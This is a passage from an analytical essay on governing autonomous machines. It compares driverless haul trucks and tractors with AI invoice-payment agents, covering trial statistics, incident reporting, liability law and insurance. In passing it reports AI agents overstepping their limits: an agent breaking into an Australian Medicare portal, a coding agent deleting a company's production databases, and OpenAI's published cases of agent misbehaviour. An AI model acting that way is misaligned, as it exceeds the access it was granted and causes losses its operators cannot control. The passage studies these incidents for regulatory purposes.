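The causes differed more between crewed and driverless trucks than the rates did. The most common hazard was a driver's lack of awareness for crewed trucks and the condition of the road, including objects on it, for driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them. A mine that buys driverless trucks should therefore expect to spend less effort on tired drivers and more on grading and clearing its roads.

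An incident rate also doesn't measure how bad each incident was. At 866 incidents per million hours, a driverless truck working 6,000 hours annually would have about five a year, so most must have been fairly minor. When a driverless truck slides into a bank, there is no driver to injure. The same number of incidents could therefore mean many fewer injuries, which is probably the strongest safety argument for the trucks.

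Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same article for a far larger improvement, a fall of more than 90% in the incident rate over four years at the mine, which they identify as BHP's Jimblebar. That figure is for the whole site, with crewed and driverless trucks counted together, whereas the 11% is the difference between the two kinds of truck, averaged over several years.

If each kind of truck had kept to its average rate, replacing every crewed truck with a driverless one would have cut the site's rate by only 11%. Something else must explain most of the fall. Jimblebar was a new mine, so its roads may have improved and its staff gained experience, which would have helped both kinds of truck. Or the driverless trucks may have started badly and improved until they were far safer than the crewed ones. The averages fit either explanation. Anyone using the 90% figure as evidence for automation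 would first need each kind of truck's rate in each year.

Rio Tinto has also reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at its driverless sites as at its crewed ones. This figure is more relevant to the danger of being hit, but it comes from the company itself, and the sites may differ in traffic and road layout as well as in whether the trucks have drivers.

### Reading a list of accidents

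Outsiders can get regulators' published accounts of incidents more easily than a mine's own log. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found 53 official summaries of incidents involving driverless haul trucks in Western Australia between January 2010 and May 2021.

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| A crewed vehicle entered a driverless truck's path | 18 |
| … of which ended in a collision | 7 |
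| A truck lost its grip on a wet road | 10 |
| Everything else | 25 |

The list is useful for finding out what can go wrong. A mine could reasonably infer from it that its biggest problem will be people driving into a truck's path. Some of the other incidents had little to do with automation. In one, lightning struck a truck, and luckily nobody was aboard.

But these counts are not rates. Seven of the 18 path incidents (39%) ended in a collision, but the share for all such mistakes may be lower, because a driver who strays across a truck's path and isn't hit may never tell anyone. The driver who passed within 10 metres of a braking truck in January 2018 didn't stop, call for help or report it. The mine learned about it from a replay of the truck's data.

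The summaries also cover only a fraction of incidents. One mine logged 998 in a few years, counting both kinds of truck, while the public list has 53 for the whole state in more than 11 years. A regulator who sees only the serious cases can't tell whether a mine's minor incidents are increasing.

Comparing the list with the record of crewed vehicles would require knowing how many hours each kind of vehicle worked. The Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Collision data highlights safety lessons* (2019) counted 172 collisions among all vehicles in the state's mines over two years. The most common activity was reversing, which accounted for 42 collisions, and poor visibility or communication played a part in two-thirds of those. These figures help identify where driverless trucks might do better, but without the hours worked they can't show whether driverless trucks actually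 do.

Deaths are too rare to show whether driverless trucks are safer than crewed ones. Vehicle hazards caused 16 of the 67 deaths in the state's mines from 2000 to 2017, less than one a year across all types of vehicle. A few driverless mines could go years without a death even if their trucks were no safer.

The manufacturers' totals are bigger. In August 2025, OpenAutonomy (2025), an industry website, repeated Caterpillar's figure of no lost-time injuries (those that keep someone off work) in 90 million driverless miles. If the trucks averaged 20 km/h, they drove for about seven million hours. The rule of three would then put the injury rate at no more than one in about 2.4 million hours, which would be impressive evidence.

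Caterpillar's safety record, however, depends on which injuries the company includes. Its website refers to injuries "attributed to autonomous vehicles". When a water cart crosses a driverless truck's path, an investigator may well attribute the collision to the water cart's driver, and any injury might then be left out. A regulator should count every injury in a collision with a driverless truck, whoever caused it, because people on the road also need protection from their own mistakes. The published record is also mostly Australian, and no comparable one appears to exist for China.

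### A trial for the invoice agents

The invoice company can run many trials quickly. Its 200 agents make 6,000 payments an hour, so they could make 300,000 in 50 hours of work. If all 300,000 payments were correct, the rule of three would put the error rate at no more than one in 100,000.

At full speed, that still allows one bad payment about every 17 hours, or roughly one every two nights.

| Payments without an error | Time needed | Error rate still plausible | Errors this allows with 200 agents |
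|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | One night with 2 agents | 1 in 160 | 300 a night |
| 48,000 | One night with 200 agents | 1 in 16,000 | 3 a night |
| 300,000 | 50 hours with 200 agents | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 17 hours |
| 90 million | 1,875 nights with 200 agents | 1 in 30 million | 1 every 625 nights |

The last row shows what a company would need to match the bottom of performance level d, which would take more than five years. One error every two nights is probably tolerable for most invoices if the company can recover the money, but it would be a poor standard for payments large enough to bankrupt a supplier.

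Checking the payments takes much longer than making them. A payment counts as correct only if somebody has checked it, and at ten seconds each, 300,000 would take 833 hours, about a month's work for five clerks. The company could instead check a random sample, but only the payments in the sample would count. A sample of 3,000 would take a little over eight hours to check, and finding no errors in it would not rule out 48 errors a night.

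Shutske's question also applies here. If only 50 of the 300,000 invoices were forgeries and the agents caught all 50, the company would know only that the agents miss no more than about 6% of forgeries like those. The other 299,950 invoices would provide almost no evidence of how well the agents detect fraud. A trial report should therefore give separate counts for forged invoices, duplicates, changed bank details and ordinary bills.

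An invoice trial has a big advantage over a tractor trial because it can expose agents to the real danger without harming anyone. The agents can work on real invoices, including real forgeries, while the bank holds every payment until a clerk has checked it. A vineyard can't safely test a tractor by driving it at a picker, because it can't undo a collision.

### Growing in stages

A regulator could give the invoice company a staged permit, like the one Monarch's petition proposed for tractors, but base the stages on how much harm an undetected fault could do.

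Suppose the company starts with two agents and checks every payment for ten nights, 4,800 in all. If every payment is correct, the error rate is probably below one in 1,600. At that rate, the company could still have 30 bad payments a night if it moved straight to 200 agents, but at most about three if it moved to 20. Ten more clean nights with 20 agents would give 48,000 correct payments, and moving to 200 agents would then again risk about three bad payments a night.

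The regulator can easily adjust this. Doubling the nights at each stage would halve the number of errors the next stage could begin with. Checking is manageable, taking about 80 minutes a night for two agents and a little over 13 hours for 20.

These limits assume that errors happen independently, which is the weakest part of the argument. All 200 agents may share a fault that appears only on the last day of the month, or when a supplier sends a credit note. A ten-night trial in mid-March would miss both. Each stage should therefore include a month-end and require a minimum number of nights and of each important type of invoice.

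### Recording near misses

Serious failures are rare, so near misses provide evidence sooner. For the invoice agents, a near miss might be an attempt to pay someone who isn't on the bank's approved list, or a forged invoice that an agent accepted before a clerk caught it. An attempt to open a system that the agent has no reason to use also counts.

Software can log all of these without relying on anyone to report them. That is an improvement on farms, where Harrison worried that immigrant workers wouldn't report a hazard, and on mines, where a driver can leave the scene. The log can also keep the invoice itself, so the company can later test another agent on it. A mine can replay the data from a near-collision but can't easily stage it again.

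Somebody still has to decide what counts as a near miss. If the company pays its staff bonuses for a low number of near misses, they will find reasons to call each one something else. The count can also rise because the monitor has improved, which is good news. A regulator would learn more from the individual cases and what the company changed after each one than from the total.

Pooling records would help with the rarest cases. Shutske proposes combining anonymised records from many companies, grouped by type of work and sensor, such as laser sensors on tractors doing tillage. Agent records could similarly be grouped by task and model version. If ten companies each checked 300,000 payments by the same model and found no errors, the combined upper limit on the error rate would be one in a million. Each company alone would need at least about two months of nights to reach that limit.

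Two officials on California's advisory committee identified problems with this. Emily Bryson of the state's pesticide regulator said that agencies lacked the staff to review so much data, which might be out of date by the time they had it. Yancy Yap, a Cal/OSHA engineer, asked how anyone could judge a tractor whose cameras and laser sensors came from different manufacturers, even if each had passed its own tests. Both problems are probably worse for agents, because models change faster than tractors and every deployer combines a model with its own instructions, software and bank. A regulator could roughly estimate how often a model misreads invoices from the records of ten companies that use it, but those records would be a poor guide to whether an eleventh company had set its payment limits correctly.

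### Deadlines for reporting

Some American states now require AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

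The invoice agents would make 144,000 payments over three nights in 72 hours, and 720,000 in 15 days. So even New York's 72-hour deadline is too late for a report to warn other customers before a shared fault has cost them several nights' payments. Such reports are more useful for working out what went wrong.

Neither deadline would apply to the invoice company, which deploys a model that someone else developed. A payment to a thief almost certainly wouldn't be serious enough to count either. The tractor proposal from California's staff would have gone further, since it covered near misses as well as accidents.

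A short reporting deadline also does little if nobody notices the incident. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In the Medicare case, nearly 12 weeks passed between the breach and OpenAI's email to the agency. If the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, a developer that rarely checks for incidents can still meet it. A regulator should ask for the dates of both the incident and its discovery, and treat a long gap between them as a problem in itself.

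OpenAI's 19 cases have the same limits as the mines' 53 summaries. They show what agents can do, including things few companies would have thought to test for, but not how often agents do it. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but dividing 19 by billions would be misleading, because many runs gave the agent no opportunity to break into anything and the company may have missed other cases.

The count also can't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than a competitor's. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. If customers or regulators punish it for that, others will learn to search less. Mines have a similar incentive, but an inspector can at least see physical damage to a truck.

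### When the record is about last year's model

Monarch collapsed before its trial ended, so the data described a tractor from a business that no longer existed in the same form. Trial data for an AI agent would become outdated even if its developer stayed in business, as soon as it released a new model.

Suppose a developer replaces its model every four months. In those 120 nights, the invoice agents would make 5.76 million payments. Even if clerks checked every payment and found no errors, the company could show only that the error rate was below about one in 1.9 million, or one error every 40 nights. Running the agents for more years would not let the company show a lower rate from its own record, because the record would restart with each new model.

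Starting from zero is slightly too strict. A regulator could reasonably let the company keep credit for the parts of its record that depend on the bank's controls, such as the bank's refusal to pay anyone not on the list. Credit for the model's judgement is harder to justify, since a new version can be better on average and still have a fault the old one didn't have.

The company could reduce the problem by running both versions side by side. The old version would keep making the payments while the new one processed the same invoices with no access to the bank, and clerks would review the cases where the two disagreed. If they disagreed on 0.5% of a night's payments, clerks would have 240 cases to review, which would take 12 hours at three minutes each. This is much less work than checking every payment, and it tests the new version on this month's forgeries. It would miss any mistake that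 both versions make, so the company would still need to check a random sample of the payments on which they agree.

It also works only while the old version is available. If the developer withdraws that version the day the new one arrives, the company must either trust a model with no record or stop the agents until the model has one. Under a staged permit, the sensible default would be to go back to 20 agents, or to two if the model is very different, and have people pay the rest of the invoices in the meantime. Doing this several times a year would be expensive, and a company that had already let its accounts staff go might not be able to do it.

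## Deciding who is liable

A trial can show that failures are rare, but it can't rule them out. If a driverless machine causes an accident, several legal rules could make someone liable, and more than one may apply.

| Route | Who pays | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | The victim's employer or its insurer | The injury happened at work, whoever was at fault |
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Reasonable care would have prevented the harm |
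| Product liability | The maker, and sometimes the seller | A defect caused the harm, in many places even if the maker was careful |
| Warranty | The seller, to the buyer | The product was not what the contract promised |
| Prosecution under safety law | The company, as a fine | The company left out a reasonably practicable precaution |

A fine goes to the state, so a prosecution punishes the company but usually pays the victim nothing.

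### An accident at a mine

Suppose a contractor's electrician is driving a pickup through a mine at night. A driverless truck turns across her path on a route that nobody has marked on the ground. It brakes too late, and the collision breaks her leg.

When a worker is injured, her employer's insurer pays for her treatment and much of her lost pay. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault, but in return most compensation systems limit her right to sue her employer.

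The mine operator isn't her employer, so she can usually sue it for negligence. She would argue that a careful operator checks the ground before opening a new turn. The operator might reply that a screen in the pickup showed the truck's path and she didn't look at it. A court that accepted both arguments could reduce her award. If it found her 25% at fault, for example, an award of $400,000 would fall to $300,000.

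A product liability claim against the truck's maker looks weak, because the truck detected the pickup and braked as designed. The claim would be stronger if the logs showed that a sensor had missed the electrician. If the brakes fell short of what the sales contract promised, the mine could also make a warranty claim for repairs and lost production, but none of that money would go to her.

The safety regulator could also prosecute the mine. Exposing workers to the danger can be an offence in itself, so the regulator could have prosecuted even if the truck had stopped a metre short. The other routes would not have been available in that case.

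### An accident on a farm

Suppose a landowner hires a contractor to till a field. The contractor uses a tractor that a dealer has fitted with the maker's driverless kit. A neighbour crosses the field on a footpath, and the tractor knocks her down.

Workers' compensation doesn't cover her, because nobody involved employs her. She has to find someone at fault, and there are four candidates. The contractor may have drawn the tractor's boundary across the path, or the landowner may have forgotten to mention the path. The dealer may have mounted a camera at the wrong angle. The maker's software may have failed to detect her in low sunlight.

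The British law firm HCR Law thinks the manufacturer is likely to be liable if a defect causes an accident while the machine is driving itself. But the neighbour first has to prove there was a defect, and the logs that could show whether there was one may be on the manufacturer's computers.

Suppose a court awards the plaintiff $1 million and puts 50% of the blame on the contractor, 20% each on the dealer and the maker, and 10% on the landowner. If the maker has gone out of business, the amount she can collect depends on local law. She collects $800,000 if each defendant owes only its own share, but she can collect the full $1 million from the other three if each is liable for the whole sum.

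The electrician had one obvious company to sue, because the mine controlled the roads, the map and the traffic, but the neighbour may have to sue four parties before she learns which one made the mistake.

### Codes and standards as evidence

To decide whether a company was careless, a court needs some idea of what a careful company would have done. Courts may use Western Australia's mining code for this. The Department of Mines and Petroleum says they may also treat the code as evidence of what people know about a hazard.

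This would help the electrician, because the code lists poor planning of roads in the control system as a risk. The mine could hardly tell a court that nobody had foreseen the danger. It could still argue that it used another method that was at least as safe. Its lawyers might also question how much weight to give a code that predates the current safety law, but the code would still show that the hazard was known.

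Voluntary standards can have a similar effect. Shutske told California's advisory committee that they are often the first thing either side turns to in a lawsuit. A tractor maker that followed ISO 18497 would present that as evidence of care, and if it hadn't, the neighbour would present that as evidence of a lack of care. But the standard sets no minimum detection rate, so a court might still have to decide whether a tractor that misses one person in a thousand is defective.

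A company's own documents can also help establish liability. Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, a paper on self-driving vehicles, predicts that litigants will examine test protocols and engineering decisions. If the invoice company's plan promised to hold every payment for an hour, and somebody removed the hold to pay suppliers faster, the plan would be strong evidence against the company. But a company advised by cautious lawyers may write a vague plan that promises very little.

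### Whether fear of liability held tractors back

A common explanation for the slow arrival of driverless tractors is that manufacturers feared lawsuits. The farm lawyer Todd Janzen, in *Updated* (2015), argued that most of the technology already existed but that using it could shift liability from the farmer to the manufacturer. Deere isn't liable if a farmer falls asleep and the tractor runs into an intersection, but it might be if its software steers the tractor there. Janzen also expected manufacturers to blame farmers for setting machines up badly, and farmers to blame manufacturers for design flaws. He again named liability as the main problem in *Case IH Autonomous Tractor*, when Case IH, another tractor maker, showed a driverless concept.

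This lawyer's opinion is plausible but comes with no data. The research institute Brookings took the opposite view about cars, arguing that courts could resolve the new liability questions without delaying the technology.

There is little direct evidence for the claim. No survey appears to have measured how much liability matters to farmers compared with price or reliability, and nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of manufacturers' contract terms. Deere, GUSS and Monarch all later sold driverless machines while the law was still unsettled, which counts against a strong version of the claim. Fear of liability may have slowed them, but expensive sensors and unreliable software could explain the delay equally well.

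The best-documented lawsuits allege that tractors failed to drive themselves, rather than that they injured anyone. Burks Tractor, an Idaho dealer, bought ten tractors from Monarch for nearly $800,000 and later sued for breach of contract and warranty. According to Farm Equipment, the dealer claims that Monarch described the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time", failed to make them work that way, and refused to take them back. A second dealer filed a similar complaint in a Seattle federal court in December 2025 (Law360, *Farmers Equipment Company v. Zimeno Inc*, 2025).

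AgFunderNews' *Monarch Tractor CEO—‘We should have pivoted harder and faster’* reports a total of three dealer lawsuits. Penmetsa, Monarch's chief executive, declined to discuss them but defended the technology, citing more than 500 machines and 130,000 hours of use by customers. The total doesn't separate driverless hours from hours with someone in the seat, so it doesn't rebut the dealers' claims.

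Legal claims like these can improve safety. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Burke Robertson (2024) recommended that customers sue for fraud or breach of warranty when car manufacturers exaggerate what their vehicles can do. The manufacturer then pays for a defect before it injures anyone.

Monarch's dealers did roughly that, but the company was running out of money. State laws generally require a manufacturer to buy back a dealer's unsold stock when their relationship ends, and several dealers invoked that right. *Farm Equipment* concluded that they would bear the losses anyway. Thorpe reports in *Caterpillar Absorbs Tech Stack from Struggling Autonomy Startup Monarch Tractor* that Monarch transferred its technology to Caterpillar for an undisclosed price, and that patent filings from February 2026 confirm the transfer. Under American law, a company that buys another's assets doesn't usually take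 on its debts, so the dealers probably can't collect from Caterpillar.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised product liability rules cover software agents as well as tractors. They apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product even if it runs in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a firm that sells somebody else's agent under its own brand. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It is also liable for defects its own updates introduce. It can't exclude any of this liability by contract.

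The victim doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but does have to prove the harm, the defect and the link between them. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to hand over evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. If proof is still excessively difficult, perhaps because it would mean explaining how an AI system works, the victim need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm.

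Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though a member state may remove this defence for certain products. A developer might use it for a fault that appeared only after billions of runs, but it would be a weak defence for harm caused by prompt injection, which security researchers have warned about for years.

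The directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with a warning from JPMorgan Chase in October that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear any losses themselves.

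### California's AB 316 and two court cases

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316 and in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the invoice company, the firm that sold it the agents and the developer of the model, although payment software was probably not the main concern. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

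The law firm Baker Botts calls the law's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Claimants still have to prove their case in the ordinary way, so the law doesn't by itself make anyone liable. Business groups feared that it would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the final text lets defendants argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame.

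The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with the excuse, but describes one who tried it. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The decision is sensible but carries little weight elsewhere, since the tribunal handles small claims and the chatbot had only given wrong information.

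A Singaporean case is closer to the invoice agents, because it involved software that made binding deals. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the platform reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the platform had broken its contract. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software to decide whether a mistake could undo the trades.

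That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but it would be hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer decided how the agent would respond to a particular invoice.

### One wrong payment

Suppose the invoice company owes a small joinery firm $20,000. A fraudster sends a convincing letter with new bank details, a clerk enters them in the supplier's record, and an agent pays the fraudster.

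The joinery firm's simplest and best claim is that the company still owes it $20,000, because paying a thief doesn't normally settle a debt to somebody else. The company can't blame the agent, in California or probably anywhere else. The company may have a better argument if the fraudster wrote from the joinery firm's own hacked email account, since some American courts ask which side could more easily have prevented the fraud.

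The loss therefore falls first on the deployer, which is reasonable. The deployer would find it hard to pass the loss on, because the bank followed an instruction that came with a valid login, and the software firm's contract probably limits its liability, often to a year's fees or less. If the fees were $3,000 a month, a one-year limit of $36,000 would cover this payment but not many more like it.

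The joinery firm may lose more than the $20,000. If it can't pay its staff that week, some may leave, and it may miss its next job. It could claim for this under its contract only if the loss was foreseeable when the two sides made it. Courts are usually reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The EU directive wouldn't help either, even if the joiner were one person working alone.

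### Where liability fails as a gate

If every deployer expected to pay for all the harm its agents did, a licence would be much less necessary. The joinery firm's case shows that legal liability doesn't cover some of the harm, and that contracts can shift liability for much of the rest away from the companies that built the agents.

Causes are also hard to prove. A supplier that hasn't been paid can't see the agent's instructions, model version or logs, and if an expert reruns the same letter, the agent may behave differently. The EU's disclosure rules would help, but only for the kinds of harm the directive covers.

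In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development too. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest to recent incidents with agents, some of which happened before any product was on sale. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, and a law about products on the market might not cover such an agent.

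Small losses can also go uncompensated. If a fault delays $500 payments to 1,000 suppliers, it holds up $500,000 in total, but few of the suppliers will hire a lawyer over $500. Moffatt could pursue $812 only because a cheap tribunal was available.

The largest losses raise the opposite problem, because the defendant may not have enough money to cover them. Suppose the invoice company hires a small payments firm with $2 million in assets to run the agents. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agents will send a whole night's payments, $24 million, to the wrong accounts. The expected loss is $240,000 a year. But the firm can lose only its $2 million, which would cover about 8% of the loss, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. A safeguard that eliminated the risk for $100,000 a year would cost less than the losses it prevented, but the firm would save money by going without it.

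The directive lets member states set up compensation funds for people injured by products whose makers are insolvent, but it doesn't require them to.

### Strict liability

Strict liability could close some of these gaps by making a company pay for harm its agents cause even if it took reasonable care. Van Sparrentak compared AI with a phone charger that explodes in somebody's house, where nobody doubts that the manufacturer should pay. Stanciuc says that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

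There are good arguments for strict liability. Negligence depends on what a careful company would do, and nobody has settled that yet for agents. A negligence rule also doesn't account for how much a company uses its agents. A careful company with 200 agents will have more accidents than an equally careful one with 20, but under negligence neither pays for the accidents that care would not have prevented. Strict liability would give both a reason to consider whether each extra agent is worth the risk.

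Companies already accept similar liability for their staff. If a clerk carelessly pays the wrong account, the employer is usually liable, however well it trained the clerk. An AI agent can't be careless in the legal sense, so without a new rule, a company could reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with agents that make the same mistakes.

The objections are strongest when the developer must pay. A developer with thousands of customers can't see which ones hold payments for an hour and which have removed every check. If it had to cover all their losses, careful customers would pay higher prices to subsidise careless ones, and some customers would drop safeguards because they no longer bore the losses. Financial losses can also spread far, because an unpaid supplier may fail to pay its own suppliers. And a rule stricter for agents than for people could discourage a company from using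 agents that make fewer mistakes than its clerks.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, objected instead that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. That objection is weak for the invoice agents, because the act doesn't give a supplier a right to compensation.

A sensible compromise would make the deployer strictly liable to outsiders for misdirected payments and for a limited range of losses that follow from them. The deployer chooses the caps, the holds and the list of payees, so it can do the most to prevent a loss. After paying, it could try to recover the money from the developer if a fault in the model caused the mistake. The joinery firm would not have to find out why the agent made the mistake.

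But strict liability would not solve the problem of the small payments firm. A company that can't afford damages still can't pay them when nobody has to prove it was negligent, unless somebody makes it buy insurance or set money aside before the agents start.

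## Finding out whether insurers will act as gatekeepers

A company that must buy insurance before its agents start has to find an insurer willing to sell it. That insurer would be risking its own money, so it would have good reason to ask what the agents can reach and who can stop them. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI, takes this idea furthest, arguing that an uncertified system would be uninsurable, "and therefore commercially unusable".

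Insurers can act as gatekeepers only where the law, customers or lenders insist on cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Builders could no longer meet the terms of their bank loans, which required that cover, and major construction projects halted without any regulator ordering it. But the insurers hadn't found any particular building unsafe, so their withdrawal stopped careful and careless builders alike.

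### How an insurer can hold a technology back

An insurer has four main ways to influence whether and how a company uses its agents.

| What the insurer does | What it could mean for the invoice company |
|---|---|
| Refuses cover | Nobody will insure unattended payments at any price |
| Excludes a risk | The company has a policy, but it doesn't pay for the agents' mistakes |
| Sets conditions | The insurer pays claims only if the bank enforces the list of approved payees |
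| Prices by safety measures | The premium falls if every payment waits an hour |

Insurance pricing has worked well in medicine. American malpractice insurers shared their claims data with the anaesthetists' professional society, which used it to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for cover. According to Trout and colleagues, anaesthesia deaths fell from one patient in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment probably explain part of the fall.

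Insurers can also make things worse. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes failures as well as successes. Some insurers mainly taught the employers they covered how to avoid lawsuits, and some cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging findings. A liability insurer loses money when its customer has to pay damages, so hiding evidence of carelessness can cost it less than preventing accidents.

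### What an insurer needs to know

An insurer needs loss data to set a price. The simplest calculation multiplies the chance of a loss by its size and by the number of times it could happen. The 200 invoice agents make about 17.5 million payments a year. If each payment is $500, one in 100,000 goes to the wrong account, and the company recovers none of the money, it loses about $88,000 a year.

A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that loses a whole night's $24 million adds $240,000 to the expected yearly loss, nearly three times as much as the everyday errors. A trial can measure the everyday errors, but the 1% is a guess. Trout and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents rarely, if ever, give exact costs. A one-year policy could also span three versions of a model that its developer replaces every four months.

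The insurer also needs a clear event that triggers payment. In most cyber policies, that event is a security failure, such as an intruder getting in, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But an agent can cause a loss using access that the company gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) cites a coding agent that deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS in April 2026. If an agent has permission to change a database, nobody has broken in. The same is true if an invoice agent uses a valid login to pay a thief.

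The two sides must also agree on how many events there were. Suppose the invoice company must bear the first $10,000 of each loss under its policy, and one fault misdirects all 48,000 of a night's $500 payments. If the fault counts as one event, the insurer owes about $24 million, but if each payment counts as a separate event, the insurer owes nothing. After September 11, insurers and the owners of the Twin Towers fought over whether the attacks were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

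An insurer needs a limit on the worst case too. It can write one into the policy, but a limit on the agents also protects the supplier. If the bank enforces a cap for each supplier, the agents' maximum loss is much easier to calculate.

The last condition, and the hardest for software agents to meet, is that different customers' losses are mostly independent, so that premiums from customers who had a good year can cover the losses of those who had a bad one.

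### What insurers did about tractors and haul trucks

Farm insurers appear to have done little to decide which driverless tractors may operate. In August 2026 an underwriting director at Grinnell Mutual, an American farm insurer, said the company was "not quite there with coverage for self-driving farm implements". A colleague said customers had hardly asked about autonomous machines. Grinnell Mutual's *Insuring Ag Robotics* explains that the company will start by reviewing data that two industry bodies pool from many insurers. The company had launched cover for crop-spraying drones earlier that year, so it can add cover for new technology when it sees a market.

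In the meantime, a driverless tractor may still be insured under an existing policy. The insurer Grinnell Mutual tells farmers to review their liability policy with an agent to find out what it covers. Nationwide typically covers damage to a tractor, including its GPS equipment, unless the policy specifically excludes the cause. Neither policy was necessarily written with driverless machines in mind, and insurers call this kind of protection silent cover. A farmer who fits a driverless kit may therefore have some insurance without having asked anyone, so the insurer isn't acting as a gatekeeper. The insurer might still dispute a claim if it was never told about the kit.

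Some insurers did respond to the electronics. Insurance Journal (2015) reported in May that other farm insurers would sell new cover from Hartford Steam Boiler, part of Munich Re. Precision Farming Dealer's *HSB's New Insurance Follows Farmers into the Field* describes an option that covered seeders, sprayers and their controls, including firmware failures. This option covered the risk of a machine breaking, which is different from the risk of a working machine running someone over. The insurer Markel offers policyholders a safety talk on driverless tractors, which is useful but doesn't stop anyone from using one.

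For autonomous tractors, insurance followed codes of practice and regulation. Australian growers had a code of practice in 2021, and Cal/OSHA set out its exposure test in 2024. In 2026, Grinnell Mutual said it was still watching the technology. That is only one insurer, and others may have set conditions in private contracts.

Because insurance contracts are private, it is harder to tell whether insurers acted as gatekeepers for autonomous haul trucks. In Western Australia the formal gatekeeper was a government official, the State Mining Engineer, who approved each mine's plan. An insurer may still have demanded changes at a particular mine without outsiders hearing about it. Large mining companies often carry much of their own risk, sometimes through a captive, an insurer the company owns. A captive can charge one mine more than another, but its owner can overrule it, so it is a weak substitute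 for an outside check.

### Exclusions for generative AI

Insurers have moved faster on AI, mostly to limit what they cover. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) compares this with what happened about 20 years ago, when insurers discovered that ordinary policies covered hacking without mentioning it. They excluded hacking from those policies, then sold separate cyber policies.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The office, which is unrelated to the standards body ISO, drafts wording that many American insurers use in their general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes a summary of each exclusion from Verisk, the office's parent company.

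| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The definition of generative AI is broad. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as covering a learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses". CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to any injury "arising out of" such a system. An insurer might even try to deny a farmer's claim by arguing that a tractor's trained camera system creates a "response" when it decides whether to brake. That would stretch the meaning of generative AI, but it matters because Grinnell Mutual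 is sending farmers to this kind of policy for cover.

AIG, Great American and WR Berkley want to go further and have asked American regulators to approve AI exclusions, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's version would reportedly apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI. Trout and colleagues report that state regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed. Insurers don't have to use an approved form, but a lawyer who spoke to Jergler expected many to do so soon.

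The standard exclusions would make little difference to the invoice company. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they almost certainly wouldn't pay for a misdirected bank transfer anyway. An exclusion like WR Berkley's would matter more in a policy that covers financial losses.

Exclusions are also a crude way to influence safety, because a company that holds every payment for an hour loses the same cover as one that checks nothing. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for rewarding careful companies instead.

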